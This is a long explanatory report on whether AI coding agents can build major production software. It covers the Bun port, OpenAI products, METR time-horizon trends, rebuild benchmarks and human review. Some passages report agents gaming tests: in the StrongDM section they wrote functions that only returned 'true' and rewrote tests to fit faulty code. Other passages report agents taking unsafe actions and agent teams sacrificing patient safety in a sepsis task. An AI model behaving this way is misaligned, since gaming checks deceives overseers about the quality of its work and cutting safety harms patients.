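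Upgrading has caused some trouble for users, but not much. In エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese developer reports that moving two tools from Bun 1.3 to 1.4 broke them in four places, all of which needed only small edits. Trigger.dev runs background tasks for other companies' software. Its chief technology officer, Eric Allam, writes in *The Bun runtime, now even bunnier* (2026) that the company began offering Bun 1.4.4 to customers on 30 October and removed Node.js from that version of its service, so Trigger.dev's own code there now depends on Bun too. Allam also mentions security fixes that Bun made in October. The two he names concern a decompression component and a compromised security certificate, and neither problem looks like an error in the port.

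### The advertising product and its six weeks

Bun's agents had an existing program to copy, but OpenAI's engineers used agents to write a new product that had to earn money. On 17 November 2026, Brian Yang, an engineer at OpenAI, gave a conference talk called "Lessons from Building a $100M Product in Six Weeks at OpenAI". According to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), he described building the ChatGPT advertising product with Codex agents and no human-written code.

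The six weeks in the title appear to be the time the product took to reach its sales figure, although the title suggests they were the time it took to build. In the abstract published by QCon San Francisco (2026), Yang described building the product with Codex "from day one" and scaling it to more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue in under six weeks. The public dates fit this reading. Goldman (2026) reported on 16 January that OpenAI would start testing ads in the coming weeks. The pilot began on 9 February and reached $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks, according to The State of Brand, a trade publication. Yang does not say in the abstract when work on the software began, how many engineers took part or how much of the code the agents wrote.

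The revenue figure is also easy to misread because it is annualised, meaning it is what a year's revenue would be if current sales continued. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) said OpenAI had "banked" over $100 million after six weeks, but at $100 million a year, or about $2 million a week, six weeks would bring in less than $12 million.

The pilot had more than 600 advertisers by late March, and OpenAI let advertisers buy ads themselves from May. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported annualised revenue of $1 billion and tens of thousands of advertisers by 31 August. Revenue on this scale shows that the software can take orders and display ads for paying customers. It is weaker evidence that the agents wrote the software well, because advertisers are paying to reach ChatGPT's audience and would probably tolerate some flaws.

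Yang said people remained responsible for the product's purpose, architecture, constraints and release decisions. He described problems including "slop", meaning poor-quality code, and agents taking unsafe actions. His team used several layers of tests, ran agents in isolated environments and reviewed their changes in batches. He advised other companies to adopt agents gradually.

Yang's main example was making a complicated part of the live system respond faster without breaking it. Engineers first measured its speed. Agents then looked for causes of delay and tried improvements, and further tests showed whether each one worked. The task suits agents because anyone can measure the result. OpenAI's assurance, reported by Axios, that ads do not influence ChatGPT's core model would be harder to test.

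### Five months inside OpenAI

According to Lopopolo's account of OpenAI's internal product, three engineers started in late August 2025 with no existing code, and the team later grew to seven. In five months they merged about 1,500 changes, or 3.5 per engineer per day. If those changes produced a million lines, each engineer would have had to read more than 2,000 lines a day to check everything. The team made human review optional and had other agents do almost all of the reviewing.

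Progress was slow at first because the agents lacked tools and a clear structure to work in. When an agent failed, the engineers worked out what it was missing and had Codex add it. They began with one long file of instructions, but it left the agents less room for the task and quickly went out of date. They replaced it with an index of about 100 lines that points to detailed documents. Automated checks and a maintenance agent keep those documents current.

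A more persistent problem was that Codex copied whatever patterns it found in the code, including bad ones. For a time the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up, but Lopopolo found that this could not keep pace with the agents. The team then wrote down its standards as fixed rules and set background agents to look for violations and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. The engineers also divided the program into layers and limited which other layers each one could use. If an agent breaks a limit, an automated check rejects its change and displays instructions for fixing it.

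The engineers decided what to work on, turned users' feedback into requirements and judged the results. Lopopolo says the product "breaks, and gets fixed", but gives no count of faults or outages, so its reliability is hard to compare with Bun's. He also says nobody yet knows whether a program written entirely by agents will stay coherent over several years.

### How the three compare

A dash marks a scale or condition that a case does not clearly satisfy.

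| | Bun 1.4 | ChatGPT ads | OpenAI's internal product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Major: about 780,000 lines of Rust in July | — (amount of code unknown) | Major: about a million lines, including tests and documents |
| Agent-written share | Nearly all the Rust, but not the older C++ | All, according to Yang | All |
| Novelty | — (a port) | New | New |
| Dependence | High: Claude Code and many other programs run on it | High: tens of thousands of advertisers | — (hundreds of colleagues, some outside testers) |
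| Expert oversight | Yes, by Bun's creator | Yes, engineers controlled design and release | Yes, though review of each change was optional |
| A year's development | — (about 15 weeks to stable release) | — (start date unknown) | — (five months to internal use) |
| Commercial target | Yes: Anthropic sells Claude Code, which runs on it | Yes | — (no stated plan to sell it) |

Bun has the best-documented record of use, but it is a port, and agents wrote less of it than the rewrite suggests. About a fifth of its code is in C++, and if people wrote all of that, agents have written only 80 to 85% of Bun.

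The internal product is new and, by Lopopolo's estimate of a tenfold speed-up, major, but too little depends on it to qualify. Three to seven engineers worked on it for five months, which is between one and three person-years, so the same work by hand would have taken roughly 12 to 29 person-years. Even if he overestimated the speed-up by a factor of three, the product would have taken more work by hand than Sumner estimated for porting Bun.

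The advertising product comes closest to the event forecasters are asking about. It is new, agents reportedly wrote all of it, and a business depends on it. The main uncertainty is its size. Advertising systems usually need software for bidding, billing, reporting and detecting fraud, and Lopopolo's team produced a million lines in five months, so hundreds of thousands of lines would not be surprising. It could also be much smaller if it relies on systems OpenAI already had. If it is large enough to count as major, agents had already built a major new production system by 2026, and only the one-year condition would still be in dispute.

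None of the three clearly took a year to develop. If that condition is a prediction about how long such projects need, Bun and the internal product are only weak evidence against it, because Bun's design was already finished when the port began and OpenAI has not released the internal product to the public.

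## Does the growth in task length give a date?

The systems described so far show what agents had done by late 2026, but a forecast also needs a rate of improvement. The best-known estimate of that rate comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. The length of the tasks that the best models can complete has grown exponentially for years. A forecaster can estimate how many hours people would need to build a large system, then extend the trend to find the date when it reaches that number.

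Such dates are years too late for work like the Bun port, but may be years too early for work whose results are hard to check.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR uses tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times, an average that one very slow attempt does not distort much. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable timings.

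An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. The curve predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a guide by a research group that tracks AI progress. One way to write it is:

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, H is the model's 50% time horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the probability of success is one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is the value of t at which (t / H)^b equals one quarter. If b were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of 4 hours and a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort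 the result.

A model's chance of success varies widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would have helped only with the last group.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a model might complete a 16-hour task in an afternoon. An agent can also spend a week on something a person would finish in a day, so a long run doesn't prove a long horizon.

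METR's human times also come from contractors who have not seen the code before, so they need longer than an engineer who maintains it. METR therefore warns that a model with an eight-hour horizon may not be able to do what an experienced employee does in a day.

### Seven months or four?

METR first published its method in March 2025, when it found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 update, increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, close to the earlier estimate, but it was 131 days measured from 2023 and 89 days measured from 2024. The horizon grows a little over threefold a year at the slowest of these rates and about seventeenfold at the fastest.

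Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days with the old tasks and 34 days shorter with the new ones. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. Over thirteen doublings, a difference of 34 days per doubling adds up to more than a year.

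There are reasons to expect slower growth. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a response to the January update, predicted that the pace would drop in 2026 or 2027. It argued that AI companies could increase their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets, but cannot keep doing so once it is a large part.

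The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, when METR published new measurements. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

### Running out of long tasks

By spring 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks, so METR had few left for comparing them. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those; the other 26 lengths were estimates.

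By February, estimates of the horizon had become very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours that month, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra adds that of the 19 software tasks in the suite that take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time.

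The November measurements use new tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The measurements appear in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The human times are again mostly estimates, however, so the new figure of about 40 hours is higher than the old ceiling but not clearly more reliable.

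In an independent statistical check, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in the human timings included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47%. METR may also have assigned its stronger contractors to the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test this.

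The other check bears more directly on extrapolation. Doublings of task length are a useful unit only if each is about as hard as the last. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

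GPT-4 had a horizon of less than 4 minutes in 2023, so some of the growth since then was in the easy stretch, and the 4.3-month doubling time might be too optimistic. But the horizon also rose from one hour with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to about twelve hours with Opus 4.6 roughly a year later. That growth was entirely above the easy stretch, and the horizon doubled every three to four months.

### Rebuilding whole programs

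MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, has much longer tasks. An agent has to rebuild a complete program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics, cryptography and compression. The agent can run the original program and is given its documentation and some example tests, but it has no internet access.

An agent solves a task only if its program prints exactly what the original prints on every test. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests, so an agent cannot succeed by storing a list of expected answers. It also scores the new program in an environment without the original, so the new program cannot pass by simply running the old one.

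In April 2026, *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented its first results as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. The best example is gotree, a toolkit for analysing evolutionary trees, with more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. At 40 hours a week, that is 80 to 680 hours, or 5 to 42 times the longest horizon METR could reliably measure that spring.

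The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. All the models could reliably rebuild the small programs, but none rebuilt any of the largest. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. When models failed, they usually still passed at least 90% of the tests.

These scores probably understate what agents could do by December, because Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models. Progress before then was fast. Epoch AI estimated that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored only about 30%. Epoch AI's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs, so its scores can't be compared with these.

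The models may also have seen the original programs during training, because the source code is public. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs that models had memorised them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, which suggests memorisation was not the main reason for their success. Epoch AI says it still can't rule out that memorisation helped.

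In the first results from ProgramBench, another benchmark in which models rebuild whole programs, no model fully solved a single task. The requirement to pass every test may explain much of the gap with MirrorCode's 56%. Even gotree did not count as fully solved under Epoch AI's strict rule, because the best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, on a rare case in a little-used command. A model could come that close on every program in a benchmark and still score zero. The share of full solutions also depends on which programs the testers choose, how much they let agents spend and how many tests the agents can see. MirrorCode is generous on the last two. It lets agents spend more than the $1 to $10 a task that many benchmarks allow, and they can run the visible tests whenever they like.

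Both benchmarks are easier than building a new product in one respect, because the program the agent has to copy already exists. The agent can run gotree to see how its copy should handle an odd input. It can also work through many of the 40 commands one at a time. Carlini's agents had a similar advantage when they compared their compiler with GCC.

### From hours to dates

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time until it reaches a given length is:

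months needed = doubling time × log2(target hours / current hours)

The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target task length divided by the starting length. A reasonable starting point is 16 hours in April 2026. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February, and two more months of growth at the faster rate would bring it to roughly 16, which is also the top of the range that METR considered reliable.

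A person-year is 2,000 hours, or 125 times the starting horizon. Reaching that length takes about seven doublings, or 30 months at 4.3 months per doubling. The largest project in the table below is sixty person-years, the work of fifteen engineers over four years.

| Size of project | Hours | Doublings needed | Date if doubling takes 4.3 months | Date if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
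| One person-year | 2,000 | 7.0 | October 2028 | May 2030 |
| Three person-years | 6,000 | 8.6 | May 2029 | April 2031 |
| Sixty person-years | 120,000 | 12.9 | November 2030 | October 2033 |

The November report of a 40-hour horizon fits these assumptions fairly well. From 16 hours in April, the horizon would grow to about 49 hours by November at the faster rate and 32 at the slower rate. If the projection restarts from 40 hours with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the dates move earlier, to July 2028 for one person-year and May 2030 for sixty person-years.

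The projected dates depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting horizon. If the starting horizon is off by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, every date moves by about five months with a 4.3-month doubling time and eight months with a 7-month one. For a project of sixty person-years, using a doubling time of 7 months instead of 4.3 moves the date back by almost three years.

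The larger assumption is that the trend will continue far beyond any task METR has used. The horizon doubled about eight times between GPT-4 in 2023 and April 2026. Reaching tasks of sixty person-years would take nearly thirteen more doublings.

Read literally, the table suggests that no agent will build a browser engine of that size by the end of 2029, the later of the two deadlines for Willison's forecast. But its dates are for one agent working alone with a 50% chance of success, and companies do not build software that way.

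### Testing the method on Bun

Sumner estimated that porting Bun by hand would take three engineers a year, or 6,000 hours. The table's earliest date for agents to reach that level is May 2029, but he merged the port in May 2026. Even with a doubling time of 89 days, the fastest rate in METR's January update, the formula still gives May 2028.

A wrong estimate of the human effort cannot easily explain the error. Even if the port were only 600 hours of work, a tenth of Sumner's estimate, the faster rate in the table would still give a date of early 2028. A better model cannot explain the error alone either. Sumner's pre-release model may have been well ahead of the models METR had measured, but a horizon four times as long would account for only two of the 8.6 doublings.

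How Sumner divided the work probably explains most of this. METR defines a task as a unit of work that people cannot trivially split into independent pieces. By that definition, solving a thousand one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. Bun had 1,448 Zig files, so 6,000 hours averages about four hours a file, well within a 16-hour horizon.

The port's 1,448 jobs were not entirely separate, because the files had to work together. But Sumner's harness could also divide much of the work of joining the files, first by package and later by failing test.

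The tests also made mistakes less serious. A failed run counts against the model in METR's measurements, but a failed test in Sumner's harness only meant more work for an agent, since only the final version had to pass. If a program can reliably detect bad work, agents with a modest success rate can keep trying until they succeed, although this doesn't help with tasks they can never do.

Finally, METR's agents work alone, while Sumner watched his agents and changed their instructions when they made mistakes. An unsupervised agent might have kept making the same mistakes for days.

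OpenAI's internal product shows that agents don't always need an existing program to copy. If Lopopolo's estimate of the speed-up is right, the product would have taken at least 12 person-years to build by hand, and at the faster growth rate agents would not reach tasks of 12 person-years until January 2030. Even tasks of four person-years would have to wait until mid-2029. But his team had the product in use early in 2026. The engineers had no old version to compare it with, but they divided the work into many small changes and gave the agents better tools and checks.

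Engineers are more likely to publish their successes than their failures, so nobody knows how many similar projects failed. The two cases show that the formula's date can be years too late for a supervised project, but not how often it will be.

Cotra saw the same pattern in March. She wrote that agents had done some "very well-specified software tasks", such as writing a browser or a C compiler, that would take people weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than the measured horizons would suggest.

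### Where agents fall behind the trend

Agents seem to do much worse on everyday work inside companies than METR's measurements imply. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI studied how well coding agents handle its own researchers' work. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). A success rate near one half implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two to four hours, ten to twenty times shorter than the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra.

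The results varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, which involve monitoring a model as it learns, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. This failure rate is worrying for this question because inference software is a production system with demanding users.

Naam (2026), an author and investor, made a similar comparison at the 80% level in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google. According to Faisal, Naam put the horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend were 33 and 41 times higher. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would delay every date in the table by 22 months at the faster rate and 35 months at the slower one. Naam also argues that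 the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer.

Naam had no METR measurements for these models, so he estimated their horizons from their scores on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities. An 80% horizon is also sensitive to the shape of the fitted curve. The internal tasks were research, where even a good researcher may find that an idea does not work. The exact ratios are therefore doubtful, but OpenAI's own figure of 46% supports the same conclusion without any conversion.

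METR has found something similar in its own tests, where agents did worse on messier tasks and their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring. In November, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

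The best models available in November also fell short on ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave six of them, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard it expects of an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

A production browser needs both kinds of work. Agents can add missing web features and count the tests that pass, as Ladybird's did. But they can't use a test suite to find out whether the browser's basic structure will still suit it in five years, or whether it is safe enough to hold a bank password. The trend may give too late a date for the first kind of work and too early a date for the second, so a single date for the whole project has little meaning.

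### Dating the hardest piece

The formula is more useful for the largest indivisible piece of a project. Suppose one part of a browser engine would take an expert a month, or 160 hours, and its components depend on each other too closely for several agents to share the work. That is ten times the April horizon, or 3.3 doublings, so the formula gives June 2027 at the faster rate and March 2028 at the slower one. Starting from a 40-hour horizon in November, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, also gives June 2027.

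If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, as in the earlier example, an 80% chance of success requires two more doublings, which moves the dates to March 2028 and May 2029. A team with good tests might not need to wait that long, because it could run the agent several times and keep the best result.

A month is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured the largest indivisible piece of a browser engine. The size of that piece also depends on what the engineers provide. A clear design lets agents work on separate parts, and a good reference, such as GCC in Carlini's project, lets them find faults separately. FastRender's agents built an early version on a structure that could not support a full browser, so choosing the structure may be one of the hardest pieces to divide. That choice is also hard to score automatically, and METR has too few such tasks to fit a trend.

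The trend can therefore give a rough date for when one agent working alone will have a 50% chance of completing a well-specified, indivisible software task of a given length. A whole project can succeed much earlier if experts divide it well and supply good tests, or much later if its hardest parts depend on judgement. METR's data also doesn't show when a company will start such a project or how long users will take to trust the result.

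## What do experts still have to do?

On projects where agents completed much longer tasks than the trend predicted, people divided the work and set up the checks. Experts on such projects have four main jobs: choosing the design, writing the tests and rules that agents must meet, judging aspects of quality that the tests miss, and taking responsibility for the release. Sumner did all four when agents ported Bun, but that doesn't prove that every large project needs a person for each job.

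### Choosing the design

Chris Lattner created LLVM, a set of components on which many modern compilers are built. He studied the code and history of the C compiler that Carlini's agents wrote. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) called the compiler a milestone. The agents laid out the basic architecture in their first major commit and wrote design documents that he admired. He compared the result to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, before years of refinement.

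Lattner also saw nothing new in the compiler's design. Compiler designers settled on this architecture long ago and have published a lot about it that the agents could learn from. Some of the agents' choices seemed to suit the tests more than programs in general, and Lattner doubted that the compiler would work well far beyond its test suite. He argued that agents do best when they can measure success, and that nobody can measure a new kind of design in advance.

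Much of a browser engine is also familiar, because several engines are open source. Choosing what would make a new browser worth having is harder. Agents did poorly on Kitesurf until Cloudflare's staff supplied a plan.

### How the design holds up

A poor design may do no harm until someone has to change the program. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having agents extend their own code over three to eight rounds. In one of the 36 problems, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files. It must later support two more languages, then add a more advanced kind of search, automatic corrections and three further languages. An agent that built its first version around Python has to redo much of it. The instructions describe only what the program should do, so the agent must choose the structure, and it never sees the tests.

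None of the 15 models completed any of the problems. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test in 14.8% of rounds. That is a harsh measure, because each round includes the tests from earlier rounds and one early mistake can make every later round fail. GPT-5.5 passed the tests of a round's main features 67% of the time.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured "structural erosion", which happens when an agent keeps adding to functions that are already complicated. They gave each function a weight:

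weight = number of paths × √(number of lines)

Erosion is the share of a program's total weight that lies in functions with more than ten paths, where a path is one of the independent routes the program can take through a function. It rose in 77% of the agents' attempts. In one program, Opus 4.7 expanded the main function from 38 lines to 240, partly by writing nearly identical code for each new option. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects. It also rose over time in 53% of those projects, so people have the same problem to a lesser degree.

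Better instructions made a large difference at the start. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to avoid wordy and over-engineered code, its average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the average for the open-source projects. But with those instructions, it passed every test in only 9.2% of rounds. In most cases, such instructions also did not stop the code from getting worse over time.

The benchmark leaves out the cleanup that a well-run team would do between rounds, as background agents did for Lopopolo's team. Experts may therefore be able to have agents fix the decline that Orlanski and colleagues measured, if somebody notices it and decides what good code looks like.

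### Writing the tests

A team at StrongDM went further than Carlini by replacing all human review with tests. StrongDM makes software that controls who can use a company's systems. Its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, started the team with two colleagues in July 2025. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives two of the team's rules: people must not write code, and they must not review it.

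Ordinary tests soon proved inadequate. Agents passed narrow tests by writing functions that only returned "true", and they could rewrite a test to match faulty code if the two were stored together. The team therefore wrote scenarios, which describe what a user would do from start to finish, and often stored them separately from the code. The team then used an AI model to estimate how often the software would satisfy the user.

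The scenarios needed other services to connect to, so agents built working imitations of six of them, including Slack, Jira and Google Docs. The team could then run thousands of scenarios an hour without reaching a usage limit or damaging a real account. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) explains that the agents worked from each service's public documentation and used the popular software libraries that connect to it as a standard for compatibility. When Willison visited in October 2025, three people had built working demonstrations in three months.

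This is the best-documented case against the need for people to read code, but it has limits. Willison describes the team releasing only one substantial program, which has about 32,000 lines, well short of major scale. McCarthy gives no figures for faults or for customers' use of the software. He also suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models, which Willison calculates as about $20,000 a month. Delinea, another security company, completed its purchase of StrongDM in March (Ordman, 2026, *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*). The purchase is weak evidence about the method because StrongDM already had an established business.

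People at StrongDM still have plenty to do, but their work is limited to specifying what the software should do and correcting the system that builds it. McCarthy's team knew access control well enough to recognise a realistic scenario, but a team new to the field might not.

Even experts find it hard to write good tests. People checked the 500 open-source problems in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified before its release. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, in which at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. The rate is probably lower among the other problems, since models failed those less often. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can reject other valid solutions. It adds that such flaws have become easier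 to detect as models improve, so agents may take over some of this checking.

### Judging what the tests miss

METR's *Research Update* (2025) measured how much tests miss. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests. METR staff then examined 15 of its solutions by hand, including four that had passed, and none was ready to use. They estimated that each of those four would need about 26 minutes of further work, typically on missing tests, documentation or formatting. The original programmers had taken 1.3 hours on average to do the whole task.

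METR later asked four maintainers of such software to judge the work of newer models. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), they reviewed 296 agent-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes, without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent judgements. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, some broke other code, and some did not solve the problem.

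The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Some of what looks like expert judgement is evidently taste, or depends on who is reviewing.

The agents in these studies had one attempt and no feedback. METR says the results do not show a fundamental limit, and the newest model in its study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the tests had missed.

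### The load on reviewers

If people must judge what tests miss, they need time to do it. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company set a goal of doubling the number of changes each engineer completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

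The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers, which examined 84% of changes, up from 19%. People examined 68% of changes, down from 89%, and often approved them without comment. The share of changes that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%.

Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that undid earlier work fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the missing comments had caught few serious faults, or perhaps the damage takes longer to appear. He and his colleagues could not tell, because they had no data on outages, undiscovered defects or how hard the code was to maintain. They cite earlier research that found AI-written code made programs more complex over time, but also a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI help.

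People also review little of what agents contribute to open-source software. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84% of agent-written changes in popular projects had no recorded review or only reviews by agents, although maintainers may have read some without commenting. Reviewing this code can take extra effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than human-written code. But He and colleagues found no extra rounds at their company, although AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance.

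Experts can review some changes less closely than others. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) covers 33,707 agent-written changes, of which 28.3% were accepted almost at once. Agents often abandoned others when reviewers gave subjective feedback. A statistical model that used simple clues such as size and file type flagged a fifth of all the changes, and these included 69% of the most demanding ones. A company could use such a model to decide which changes its experts should review first.

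AI reviewers save maintainers time but may discourage contributors. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that open-source projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer received more changes at first, but later received fewer than comparable projects. It also became less clear who owned their code. A commercial team can keep paying its engineers to contribute, but it would still need to know who is responsible for each part of the code.

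### Teams in which no agent checks the whole

Adding more agents does not guarantee more checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders. All agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could achieve both with the data provided, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

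Teams chose less safety than single agents did, though the gap varied by model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance audience size against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points, so more capable models did not always have larger gaps.

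The likely cause is that each coder kept to its own part. In the sepsis task, teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it when they noticed. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but much less of it in the recommender task.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. This brought teams close to the single agents' results in most cases.

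Larger projects could have the same weakness. FastRender's harness split the work similarly, but among up to 2,000 agents. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test teams of that size or models from other companies. With hundreds of agents, each would probably have a smaller part and less reason to run the complete program. One safety lead might not be able to check a million lines of code, and a separate lead for each part could recreate the original problem. Bun's agents avoided some of this because Sumner made them run a test suite that covered the whole program.

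These experiments show that somebody has to design the team so that one member is responsible for the whole system. The safety lead was itself an agent, so the results are not evidence that a person must check it.

### Taking responsibility for a release

McCarthy's team removed people from code review, but customers and courts may still want to know who is responsible if the software fails. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) points out that responsibility might lie with the engineers who designed the process, the company that made the model or the company that sold the software. Auditors have no established way to assess software that some agents wrote and others tested, and they cannot easily tell whether the two groups share blind spots. Sellers still use the disclaimers they used when people reviewed the code.

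Companies can release software despite these gaps, and broad disclaimers may make that easier. The gaps matter more to buyers of products such as browsers or security tools, where a hidden flaw could expose the buyers' customers.

Some organisations already require a person to take responsibility for AI's work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that open-source projects generally allow AI help but require contributors to disclose it and answer for the result. Lattner expects engineers at Modular to understand and validate AI-written code as thoroughly as their own. Yubico (2026), which makes security keys, announced a product with Delinea that can prove a verified person authorised an agent's action, though not that the person understood what they were approving.

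### Do experts get better results?

Rašić's browser is still the strongest counterexample to the need for experts, since he gave Claude no technical help and never read the code. No one appears to have given experts and non-experts the same large project and compared the results, but three smaller studies are relevant.

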